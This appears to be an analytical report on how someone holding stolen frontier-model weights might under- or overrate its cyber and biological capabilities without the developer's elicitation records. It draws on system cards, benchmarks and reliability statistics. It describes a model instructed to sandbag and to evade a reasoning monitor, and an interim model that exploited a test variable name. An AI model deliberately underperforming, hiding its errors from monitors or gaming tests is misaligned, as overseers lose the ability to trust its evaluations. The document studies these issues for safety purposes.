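# Judging a stolen frontier model's dangerous capabilities without the developer's test results

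## What the developer knows and what a thief would lack

Leading AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test new models for dangerous abilities before release. They check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, whether it could break into well-defended computer systems, and how much technical work it could complete unsupervised. A model consists of its *weights*, a very large file of numbers learned in training. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. But the file doesn't describe what the model can do, so even its developer has to find out by testing it.

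A thief who took only the file would have to repeat those experiments or guess. The *operator*, the person, group or state running the stolen model, might underrate the model and later run into abilities the team had not planned for, or overrate it and stake a project on work it does badly. Either mistake changes the risk of proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to people who lacked them.

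*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, through careful prompting, tools, further training or more computing time. Much of this work goes into the *scaffold* (or harness), the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's performance on a simple test and its performance after strong elicitation, and only experiments can measure it. *Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. A model can pass a written virology test and still give little uplift to a user whose cell cultures keep dying.

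### No confirmed theft so far

The International AI Safety Report 2026, the latest official review of AI risks, states that no confirmed theft of model weights was known as of December 2025. Later evidence is patchy. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to access their weights. The companies did not immediately comment, and no reply to Khanna is publicly known. Alper's Reuters article, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, says that few cases are known in which malicious actors stole weights. This is less definite than "none", and it does not distinguish frontier models, the most capable of their time, from lesser ones.

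Weight theft differs from distillation, which *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* (Shepard and Eastland) describes as a company training its own model on another model's outputs. A company that does this never holds the original file. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities "extracted from American models". Extraction can mean distillation, so the phrase alone does not show that anyone took weights.

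*Open-weight models*, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to run, are the closest thing to a stolen model that outsiders can study. The user has the weights, and the developer can hardly monitor how they are used. But the developer of an open-weight model wants people to succeed with it and can supply instructions, which nobody would write for a thief.

### How OpenAI built its record of GPT-6 Astra

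A developer's *elicitation results* are its record of what elicitation found, including the methods and set-ups behind each number. The public part usually appears in a *system card*, a report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model on 3 September 2026, gives an idea of the work involved.

Much of that labour goes into getting around refusals. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal scores the same as not knowing the answer. On some tests OpenAI counts every refusal as a success, which gives an upper bound. On others it runs a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without the usual refusals. One biology test, which OpenAI built with Gryphon Scientific, has 60 multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting and *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and do not fully write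 down. The experts' consensus answers score 80%. Astra scored 63.33% without correction and 90.00% with refusals counted as successes, so the correction determines whether it beats the experts. An operator who ran a similar test on the released weights would get about the lower score, unless they first trained the refusals away or made the same correction.

Removing refusals does not always reveal more capability, and it revealed almost none on two biology tests. On predicting how mutations change the function of the human protein SHP2, the standard Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version scored 0.35. On predicting which animals' cell receptors would admit three bat coronaviruses, the standard version scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version scored 0.45.

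The same problem arises in cybersecurity. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* quotes OpenAI's admission that the models which broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026 were running "with reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". In OpenAI's tests of Astra, the model completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit (code demonstrating that a software flaw is usable) under standard safeguards, and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the setting for approved defenders. The ordinary product is therefore a poor guide to what Astra can do. Some of the safeguards are separate monitoring programs on OpenAI's servers, which a thief would not get by stealing the weights, while others are refusals trained into the weights themselves. OpenAI does not say how much of the roughly 90-point difference comes from each.

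A tester also needs something to compare a score with. OpenAI had 12 independent scientists with doctorates take a test of 156 questions about realistic errors in laboratory protocols that are not available online. The 80th-percentile expert scored 36.4%, and Astra scored 48.44% before any correction for refusals. Without the scientists' scores, a tester might well have taken 48% for a mediocre result. For the harder question of whether Astra could help an expert create a novel threat, OpenAI used several sets of unpublished laboratory data, including measurements of 411 SHP2 mutations from the company Velocity Bio. It consulted 14 outside experts on the pass marks for three of the tests. Astra scored below the pass mark on all four of these tests.

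Reading the transcripts mattered as much as collecting the scores. In a protein-binding test that OpenAI has since retired, the model had to pick the true binders from sets of five candidates without knowing how many each set contained. Some interim versions of the model inferred that there was exactly one, because the name of a variable in the test environment contained "single_true". A tester who saw only the scores might have mistaken this inference for skill in biochemistry.

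OpenAI first tested Astra's cybersecurity capabilities on public benchmarks, but these soon became too easy to measure them. ExploitBench asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine used in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. The score combines the model's results from five attempts at each flaw, and Astra reached 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI suspected that memory had helped. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled another from the historical record and used that instead. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI addressed this by testing Astra on a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

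The developer also has expert staff. OpenAI's security experts set Astra to attack a browser and an operating-system kernel, both hardened against intrusion, and did not allow themselves to give it hints. Astra ran in the standard version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with web access and up to 64 subagents. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that the browser build it had attacked lacked some of the production version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. An operator with no one able to notice the missing protections would have overrated the model at hour 29, and would have kept overrating it if Astra had been unable to adapt the attack.

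OpenAI's closest category to autonomy is AI self-improvement. Its tests include debugging the company's own research experiments, speeding up the training of a small language model, and improving an existing model within five hours on a single H100 chip. Astra scored 78.05% on 41 real bugs that had each taken hours to days of OpenAI researchers' time, which is below the company's indicative threshold for High. Overall, OpenAI concluded that Astra does not reach High in this category.

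Outside evaluators checked parts of this. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, worked with pre-release and helpful-only versions of Astra, and with the production classifiers switched off. The UK AI Security Institute measured Astra's *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. On mathematics problems that Astra had to solve without writing out its reasoning, its time horizon was 30.9 minutes at a 50% success rate, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that the estimate may be inflated because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training. Even with the developer's cooperation, the institute had limited time for testing and could not do everything it wanted.

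OpenAI calls its own results a "lower bound on potential capabilities". More prompting, further training, longer runs or a different scaffold could bring out behaviour that nobody has yet seen. A model might also hide its abilities. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and when it also told the model to evade detection, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The experiment shows that Astra can underperform when instructed, but it is little evidence of whether Astra would do so unprompted. Even the developer, then, has only an estimate of what the model can do, though a better one than the thief has.

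### Ceiling and reliability

A model can be judged by its *ceiling* or its *reliability*, and the two judgements can differ. The ceiling is the best performance the model can reach on a task with strong elicitation. Reliability is how often the model succeeds in the operator's own conditions.

Irregular, a security firm, tested Astra for OpenAI on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack exercises. Astra solved nine at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The first number is evidence of the most Astra can do and the second of how reliably it succeeds, though only in Irregular's conditions. An operator with a weaker scaffold could get a lower rate from the same weights. Someone who had seen only one successful run would know that the task was possible but hardly anything about how often to expect success.

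Whether a model's ceiling or its reliability matters more depends on the consequences of failure. A program can check within seconds whether an exploit has opened a system, so an attacker working on a private copy of the target can let the model fail nine times and use the tenth attempt. A novice following laboratory advice has no such check, and a wrong answer may waste weeks of work or expose the novice to harm. An assessment can therefore underrate a model's ceiling and overrate its reliability, and a single verdict of "too high" or "too low" would hide this.

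### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

The timetable of Astra's cyber designation shows how long the judgement can take with every advantage on the tester's side. On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, the top level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The announcement followed several days of internal evaluations. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

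- It can find and exploit zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI assigned Astra that level on 1 September, after 25 days in which it gathered more evidence and ran additional tests on a model it had built itself.

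Even with the developer's help, two skilled teams reached somewhat different conclusions about the limits of Astra's abilities. OpenAI's experts had watched it break a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular tested it on FrontierCyber, a benchmark that uses real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest and did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. Different targets and time limits may account for some of the difference between the two teams' findings. A thief would have had less information than either team.

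A thief who had taken Astra's weights on 7 August would have found a definition and a warning in the public record, but no scores. By 3 September the thief could have read the system card. Even less is public about unannounced models still in development, which are presumably attractive to steal because they are often more capable than anything on sale. In July, according to ITPro, OpenAI disclosed that "an even more capable pre-release model" had taken part in the Hugging Face break-in alongside GPT-5.6 Sol. An operator could get a hint of that model's rank from the disclosure, but could not learn where its limits lie.

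### What an operator could read, and what they would have to rebuild

The public record on a released model is substantial. OpenAI publishes scores, pass marks, expert baselines and the findings of outside evaluators. It also outlines the set-up for the browser attack, including the reasoning effort and the number of hours. An operator who reads this learns that the model can score at least that high, which is a good reason to keep testing after a bad first week. OpenAI also publishes corrections. On 22 September it revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark because the original tests had been misconfigured, a mistake that an operator working alone might never discover.

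OpenAI withholds product names, detailed configurations and the mechanics of the exploits, since some systems may remain unpatched. It also withholds its three detailed biological threat scenarios, which it shared only with selected third parties, and an internal report on safeguards. It does publish a few abridged transcripts. The card's account of dangerous capabilities explains why OpenAI retired certain tests, but it does not list the prompts and scaffolds that the company tried and abandoned. Without a record of those failures, an operator would find it hard to tell whether a model cannot do a task or the set-up does not suit the model.

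An operator could rebuild some of the record. ExploitBench and three of the other cyber benchmarks are public, and anyone holding the weights can run the model many times and train away at least some of its refusals. But the easiest tests to rebuild may be the least useful. A perfect score on ExploitBench gives only a lower bound on the model's ability, and part of the score may reflect memorization. The harder tests require money, doctoral scientists to set a baseline, exploit developers who can tell a weakened browser from the real one, and unpublished laboratory measurements. The operator could get OpenAI's own research bugs only through a second theft.

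### Know-how outside the file

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report published in July by the research organisation RAND, is about that second theft. It defines algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These include elicitation methods: the report counts scaffolding and harnesses among the insights that improve a finished model's output, and lists few-shot prompting (putting a handful of worked examples into the request) as "a capability elicitation method". A particular model's test results fit the definition less obviously, so the report's argument applies more to the methods in a developer's record than to the scores.

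A company can guard its weights in one place, but its insights are scattered across code, documents, chat channels, engineers' laptops and people's heads. Some run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while others, such as a new prompt format, can be explained in a few sentences of conversation. A thief who copies the weights therefore gets few of these insights automatically, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. The scattering also helps the thief. The 20 specialists they consulted rated recruitment, careless talk and other human routes as highly feasible for adversaries at every level of skill. Someone able to steal weights from a frontier company may well be able to find out from its engineers how they use them.

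A stolen model would answer questions on the first day, but perhaps not at its full capability. The RAND report says that possession of the weights gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability", with no further research needed, but it also treats scaffolds and prompting methods as ways to raise a model's capability. The operator would not know how much capability was missing. How serious this is depends on how quickly publicly known methods get close to the developer's results, which the RAND report does not measure.

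### Three kinds of operator

What the operator of a stolen model would lack depends on who the operator is, and three cases cover most operators. The first is a state programme, run by an intelligence service, a military laboratory or a company under their direction. It can pay for computing power, employ virologists and exploit developers, and build realistic targets to test against. It is also the most likely to have gained access to the developer's documents, or to an employee, along with the weights.

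A rival AI company comes closest to matching the developer's skills. Its engineers already elicit performance from their own models and could run the stolen one through the same scaffolds and tests within days. They would be weaker where the developer relied on outsiders, because a company hiding a theft can hardly hire SecureBio or Irregular to check its conclusions, and its own staff may have no experience with dangerous biology.

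A small criminal or extremist group would probably not carry out the theft itself and would depend on a leak, a purchase or a gift. It might struggle to run a frontier model at all. It would have public benchmarks, public scaffolds and its members' own knowledge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning are cheap enough for small teams or individuals to improve a publicly available model, so such a group is not helpless. But it could not easily hire an expert who can tell whether a fluent answer about a virus would work.

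## Theoretical reasons to expect each error

An operator who has the weights but not the developer's elicitation results must judge the model mostly from their own trials. After only a handful of trials, they can easily make the unsound inference that a model that failed cannot do the task, or that one that succeeded will succeed again. Simple arithmetic shows roughly how wrong each inference could be.

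### What a failure leaves open

Success is much stronger evidence than failure. If a stolen model breaks into a practice network, the operator knows that it can. If it fails, it may lack the skill, the prompt may have been poor, or the scaffold may have lacked a tool that the model needed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can therefore establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but never upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a tester has elicited the model's best performance. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) also treats testing as a way to estimate a lower bound in its mathematical model. It recommends dividing effort between tests near the currently estimated frontier and tests of more severe capabilities. An operator who tests only for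 the capabilities they expect cannot discover more severe ones.

A few trials give only an imprecise estimate of the model's success rate, even in the set-up that the operator used. Suppose the model attempts an exploit ten times and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^10, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 26%. A model that succeeds one time in five would fail all ten attempts in about 11% of such experiments.

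The bound also applies only to that set-up. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that repeated-try scores describe the current model, and neither predict nor limit what it could do after further training. Nor do they predict or limit what it could do with a better scaffold. Suppose a new scaffold raises the success rate to 30% a try. The chance that at least one of ten independent tries succeeds is then 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. An operator who gave up after the first ten failures would have abandoned a task that the model would almost certainly complete within ten tries using the new scaffold. The 30% is illustrative, and experiments have to show how large such gains are in practice. But the UK's AI Security Institute warns that testers who skip elicitation may significantly underestimate what skilled or malicious users could achieve.

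Sometimes a model fails because the test is faulty. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models five attempts at each of a set of office-style jobs done through software interfaces. Every model failed every attempt at 18 of the 226 longer jobs, even though the researchers had a reference solution to each that passed the grader. The grader was checking intermediate steps that the instructions did not mention, and the researchers leave open whether the models failed for this reason or because they lacked the ability. An operator with one model and a home-made test would have seen only the failures.

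Those 95 failed attempts at each job are also weaker evidence than they seem, because attempts by the same model, or by closely related models, tend to fail for the same reasons. When Wan and colleagues count each model as a single trial, the upper bound on a model's chance of passing such a job within five attempts is 14.6%. When they instead count the roughly seven independent training pipelines behind the models, the upper bound rises to 34.8%. If an operator's ten runs all used the same misconfigured tool, the ten failures may be little more evidence than one, and the upper bound after one failure is 95%.

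An argument on the LessWrong page *we are likely in an ai overhang and this is bad* suggests a rough way to estimate how much capability the operator of a stolen model is missing. It starts from the model's performance on the kinds of task that its developer trained it on most directly, and assumes, to be cautious, that better elicitation could bring performance on messier tasks up to the same level. The operator could try this, but would have to guess which tasks the developer had used in training. Because the method is meant to give a cautious maximum, an operator who treated its estimate as the likely result would overrate the model.

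A judgment that a model lacks a dangerous capability can also go out of date. *Safety Cases* (2024), which covers how developers could justify claims that an AI system is safe, warns that advances in scaffolding after release may make a harmless model dangerous. It says developers who argue that a model is safe because it is incapable should demonstrate a large margin of safety. As public scaffolds improve, an operator's judgment of a stolen model could be right in March and wrong by September, even if the model hasn't changed.

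### From one good answer to a long job

Observers may overestimate a stolen frontier model's capabilities because such models are best at giving fluent, often correct answers to single hard questions. *AgentWorld* (2026) calls it a common mistake to run a task once, see it succeed and declare the system ready. One success in one try is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 5%.

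The problem grows when a job has many steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and any failed step makes the whole job fail, a 20-step job succeeds with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 90% per step, it succeeds about 12% of the time. Few people would notice the difference between 95% and 90% by trying a model for an afternoon, but it cuts the chance of finishing the job by two-thirds. To show with 95% confidence that a step succeeds at least 95% of the time, an operator would need 59 trials without a failure.

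Published scores are of limited help. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many studies report only the success rate on the first attempt, and too often they estimate it from a single run. Time horizons can mislead too, since the headline figure usually refers to a 50% success rate. An operator who gives a day's work to a model with an eight-hour horizon should therefore expect it to fail about half the time. The evaluation organisation METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that models' horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, and that it had too little data to measure horizons confidently at very high success rates such as 95%.

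### When tries and steps are not independent

These calculations assume that attempts, or steps, succeed and fail independently, which is convenient but often false. METR's original method of fitting its success curves makes a similar assumption about runs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) calls that assumption "certainly wrong", but adds that the curves may still be right. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, which found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs of the same task, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

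This makes the ceiling harder to reach with repeated tries. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that when attempts share some hidden condition, the chance of at least one success is lower, and the chance of succeeding every time is higher, than if the attempts were independent. Suppose a model averages 30% because it always breaks into three targets out of ten and never into the other seven. Ten tries at a randomly chosen target then have a 30% chance of at least one success, far below the 97% calculated above. An attacker free to choose among targets would still do well, but one who had to break into a particular system might not.

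Multiplying a model's success rates on individual steps can underestimate its success on a whole chain. In Wan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 passed individual subtasks 94.9% of the time on average. An operator who relied on multiplication alone would have predicted a success rate of about 35% on chains of 20, roughly half the actual 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which checked only the final result and the earlier steps it depended on. Wan and colleagues also think that a model that copes with the early parts of a job tends to cope with the later ones. Multiplication can also overestimate success, because a small unnoticed mistake at step three may spoil later steps that the model would have done well on their own.

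Researchers have looked for a better rule and not settled on one. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute that the task would take a human. On this model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, and the horizon at 99% success is about one-seventieth of the horizon at 50%. Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton that found the risk falling as tasks went on. A falling risk makes very long tasks more feasible than the constant rate implies, and high reliability on short tasks harder to achieve. Ord also noted that two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 in their estimates of the 99% horizon.

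Zhao disputes the inference that the risk declines. Tasks that take humans equally long can differ in difficulty for a model, and the long tasks that a model still completes are disproportionately the easy ones. The average curve can therefore flatten even if the risk within every task is constant or rising. Zhao used repeated runs to separate differences between tasks from the risk within each task. For five frontier models in METR's older dataset, the results suggested that the risk does not simply decline, but only under assumptions that the data cannot verify. In the newer dataset, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The 36% figure is therefore better treated as a warning about long jobs than as a forecast. An operator who needs to know whether the model can finish a particular long job has to run that job several times.

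### Too low and too high at once

The same operator can make both errors about the same model. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p*, its chance of succeeding at least once in several tries is higher than *p*, and its chance of succeeding every time is lower, unless *p* is 0 or 1. Someone who tries each task once and judges the model by its score will therefore tend to underrate what it can do in several tries and overrate how reliably it succeeds.

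The gap between succeeding once and succeeding reliably can be very large. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 46.28% of single attempts. It succeeded at least once on 84.81% of the tasks, but its estimated chance of 20 successes in a row averaged only 11.75%. The Chinese model Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89% of tasks, the highest share of any model, but its estimate for 20 in a row was 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single attempts, with 58.31%, but second on consistency, with 46.89%. The ratio between succeeding at least once and succeeding reliably differs from model to model, so an operator cannot assume that a stolen model has the same ratio as one they know.

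The set-up in these tests was at least competent, and an operator with a weak scaffold can misjudge a model by more. For example, a team might have a stolen model attack a practice target ten times, see ten failures and conclude that the model can't hack. It might then ask the model for a 20-step plan to set up a piece of infrastructure, check three of the steps, find them excellent and start work. The two errors would not cancel out, because the team may have dismissed an attack that a better scaffold would make nearly certain to succeed and committed itself to a plan with perhaps a one-in-three chance of working.

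### Feedback in software, biology and unsupervised work

How long either mistake lasts depends on how quickly the operator can find out that they were wrong. Much software work has fast, automatic checks, which let an operator discard failed attempts at a single task and retry failed steps in a long chain. The 20-step job, with a 90% chance of success at each step, succeeds about 12% of the time. If the operator can check each step and repeat a failed one once, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole job 82%. This assumes that a retry also has a 90% chance of success and that a failed step does no damage. Both are often true on a private copy of a target, but on a live network a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

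Laboratory work is harder to retry, because a biological experiment may take days or weeks to give a result and each attempt uses up material. When an experiment fails, a novice operator may not know whether the model's advice was wrong or their own technique was poor, since much of the skill is tacit. An operator who has read many fluent answers will probably overrate the model before starting. After several failures, they may blame the model for their own poor technique and underrate it.

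Developers also have trouble judging biological capabilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, observes that researchers cannot see whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with AI, but can test whether a model helps people pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. A malicious operator without the developer's scruples could in principle try to build a weapon, but the trials would be few, slow and somewhat dangerous to the operator. In practice the operator would also have to rely on proxies, probably cheaper and worse ones than the developer's, and a high score on a written test encourages overestimation.

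Long unsupervised tasks fall between these cases. The work happens on a computer, but nobody checks each step, and a failed job can look like a finished one. Wan and colleagues examined 219 failed runs of their 20-step jobs, after setting aside the groups of jobs most affected by the grading problem. The model asked for clarification or reported that it was stuck in only seven of them. In the other 212 it submitted an answer but failed at least one of the grader's checks. In 169 of the failures the model had done the underlying work correctly but got the final report wrong, for example by giving a wrong value or leaving out a field. Nearly all of these came from two of the simulated environments, so the proportion may not apply to other work. But an operator who checked only at the end would have found what looked like a completed report in almost every case.

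METR noticed a related weakness when it read agents' transcripts for its 2025 study. The agents seemed to struggle when they lacked clear feedback loops or had to seek out relevant information themselves. Models have improved a lot since then, but checking their work has not necessarily become easier for the operator, because a more capable model can also produce a more convincing wrong report, and a specialist may need days to check a week's worth of work.

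### Comparing the testers with the adversary

Whether the operator reaches the developer's estimate of the capability ceiling depends largely on who is better at elicitation. In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Joshua Clymer distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. *Human-bounding elicitation* tries to establish the most that a human adversary could achieve by modifying the model or building software around it. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* tries to establish how dangerously the model might behave in deployment, for example if it had hidden its abilities during testing. An operator's ability to judge and exploit a stolen model falls under human-bounding elicitation.

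In human-bounding elicitation, a team of testers stands in for the adversary. The result is a credible upper bound only if the testers are at least as capable as the people they represent, which Clymer calls "a comparison of labor and skills". In his example, a team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber all the lone-wolf terrorists who might use the model and be more skilled. The team could not outdo the whole open-source community, but it could stay ahead of the terrorists by reading the same published methods.

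Barnett and Thiergart similarly conclude that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, who lack resources and expertise, but might not match a state, which can have plenty of both. Outsiders can hardly judge a state's abilities because the information is classified. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites the European Union's AI Code of Practice, which requires signatories to use elicitation methods that match the capabilities of potential misuse actors. That requirement is very demanding if one of those actors is an intelligence service with a copy of the weights.

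Theft removes one of the developer's advantages. Evaluators can normally fine-tune the model or use a version that does not refuse, while outsiders cannot. Barnett and Thiergart write that if weights leak, attackers will be "on essentially the same footing as the evaluators". That is right about access to the model but too strong as a general claim. The small extremist group described earlier would have the developer's weights but none of its virologists, exploit developers or months of practice. It would very likely underestimate the most the model can do. Its low estimate might still fairly describe what the group could do with the model that month, but it would become dangerous, to others and perhaps to the group itself, when the group's methods improved.

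Methods for drawing out a model's capabilities improve over time, and a developer can usually guard against this by repeating its tests as new scaffolds appear. Clymer notes that this works as long as the model remains secure on the developer's servers. After a theft, the developer could still learn from its own copy that the model had become more dangerous, but it could no longer restrict the thief's copy.

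Elicitation may also become easier. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that future systems may be competent at long tasks without much help from scaffolds or special tools, though they call this very uncertain. If that happens, amateurs would get closer to the model's full capabilities with little effort, and underestimation would become less common, but overestimating reliability would remain just as easy.

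### Would a thief who paid dearly keep testing?

Stealing frontier weights would be expensive and risky, so a thief presumably believes that the model is valuable. They might therefore keep testing after a few bad results until they found the capabilities they expected. This argument has some merit, especially for a state programme with a budget and people to report to.

Strong confidence in the model helps an operator only if they also doubt their own methods. Suppose an operator is 90% confident that the model can do a certain task, with a 30% chance of success per try in a good set-up and no chance in a bad one. Ten tries fail. If the operator was sure that the set-up was good, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) lowers their confidence from 90% to about 20%. If they thought the set-up was equally likely to be good or bad, their confidence falls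 only to about 82%, and the sensible next step is to change the set-up. The cost of the theft supports the initial 90% in both cases, but it is not evidence that the set-up is good. The developer's elicitation results would have helped the operator judge that.

The price is also weak evidence about any particular ability. A company that stole a model to improve its coding products may test its coding for months and never learn what it can do in biology. A sophisticated group may not need to persist with the model at all. Barnett and Thiergart think that when a model does not greatly exceed human ability, such actors might find it easier to pursue their goals directly. They expect these actors to invest heavily in elicitation if the model offers new capabilities or large savings. The operator has to judge in advance whether the model offers either, so someone who underrates it at the start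 may never do the work that would correct the mistake.

A high price can also encourage overestimation. People who have spent heavily, or promised results to a superior, have a reason to treat an impressive demonstration as proof that the theft was worthwhile. Further testing would reduce this error only if they counted failures as carefully as successes. The argument from price also applies only to those who paid that price. A copy can pass to an ally, a buyer or a group that finds it online, and someone who got the file cheaply may give up after ten failed attempts.

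## Experiments on how testing effort changes the measured capability

To measure how much capability a weak test misses, researchers test the same model twice, once in an ordinary set-up and once in a better one. The gains range from almost nothing to a factor of twenty or more. They depend heavily on the task, and some of the largest can't be interpreted properly without knowing what the researchers compared.

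### Tools and repeated attempts

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests in which a language model had to exploit flaws in small programs. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models, scored 0.05 out of 1 on the tests about buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into memory than it has reserved space for. Meta's researchers concluded that the language models of that time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

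Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically difficult. Unlike a human researcher, the model received a whole source file and had to reply at once with a single input that would break the program, without writing out any reasoning. They built a scaffold called Naptime, which gave the model a code browser, a debugger, a way to run Python scripts and an automatic check of its answers. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.05 to 1.00, which they reported as a gain of "up to 20x".

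The arithmetic is right, but it compares one attempt in Meta's set-up with at least ten in Naptime. With twenty attempts each, the scaffold multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's score by five, from 0.20 with Meta's original prompt. With one attempt each, it multiplied the score by about 35, from the 0.02 that Glazunov and Brand got when they reran Meta's test to 0.71 in Naptime. A multiple of a number so close to zero isn't very informative. The more useful finding is that the model went from almost always failing to usually succeeding, and that most of the change came from the tools.

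Naptime made less difference on a second group of tests, which involved more complicated memory errors. Glazunov and Brand had also improved how the test environment detected crashes, and this alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score from 0.16 to 0.32. Adding Naptime raised it only to 0.36. Over twenty attempts the gap was larger, with scores of 0.76 with Naptime and 0.42 without it, but some of the programs had an unintended easy solution. After the researchers removed it, the scores fell to 0.55 and 0.32. On a single attempt at the corrected tests, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with Naptime than without it. An operator who built a good scaffold but tried it only once per task could have concluded that tools don't help.

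Weaker models gained less on the buffer overflow tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 with Naptime and twenty attempts, against 0.19 without Naptime. Glazunov and Brand suspected that smaller models struggled to use several tools in sequence, but they also found that their prompt, like Meta's, didn't mention that the model had to exploit a flaw. After they added a sentence saying so, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model, rose from 0.26 to 0.72. Adding the sentence is easy, but someone has to read the transcripts to see that it is needed.

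Even after these gains, Glazunov and Brand thought models needed substantial progress before they could matter much to professional security researchers. Models have improved a great deal since, and many now come with tools. Naptime is therefore better evidence of how a test can mislead than of how large the elicitation gap is today.

### Larger computing budgets

More recent experiments have focused on how long a model is allowed to work. Testers usually set this limit in *tokens*, the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes. In March 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular reran some of their private cyber tests with unusually high limits, up to 50 million tokens a run at AISI. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to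 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The two organisations warn that their samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that they could not fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

The longer runs were cheap. AISI paid about $10 for an average run at the 50-million limit and less than $60 for the most expensive. At that average, five runs at each of 71 tasks, the number in a later AISI study, would cost about $3,550. A thief would pay for hardware instead of access from the developer, so the price would differ, but any operator able to run a frontier model could probably afford some long runs. They might still not try them if the short runs had failed and they saw no reason to expect longer ones to do better.

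Small token limits reduce measured performance most on the longest tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that a job a person finishes in a minute takes an AI agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long job takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. For cyber tasks at an 80% success rate, AISI estimates that the time horizon of the best current models rises from roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. An operator who used the smaller limit would see the model do well on short jobs and fail at long ones, and couldn't tell from those results whether the failures came from the limit or from the model's lack of ability.

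Some evidence suggests that a small token budget does not always understate a model's capability. The six longest tasks in AISI's main cyber suite take an expert an estimated eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed all six on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. The small budget did not lower the model's score on these tasks. The harder problem for the testers was that the suite had no tasks long enough to make the model fail.

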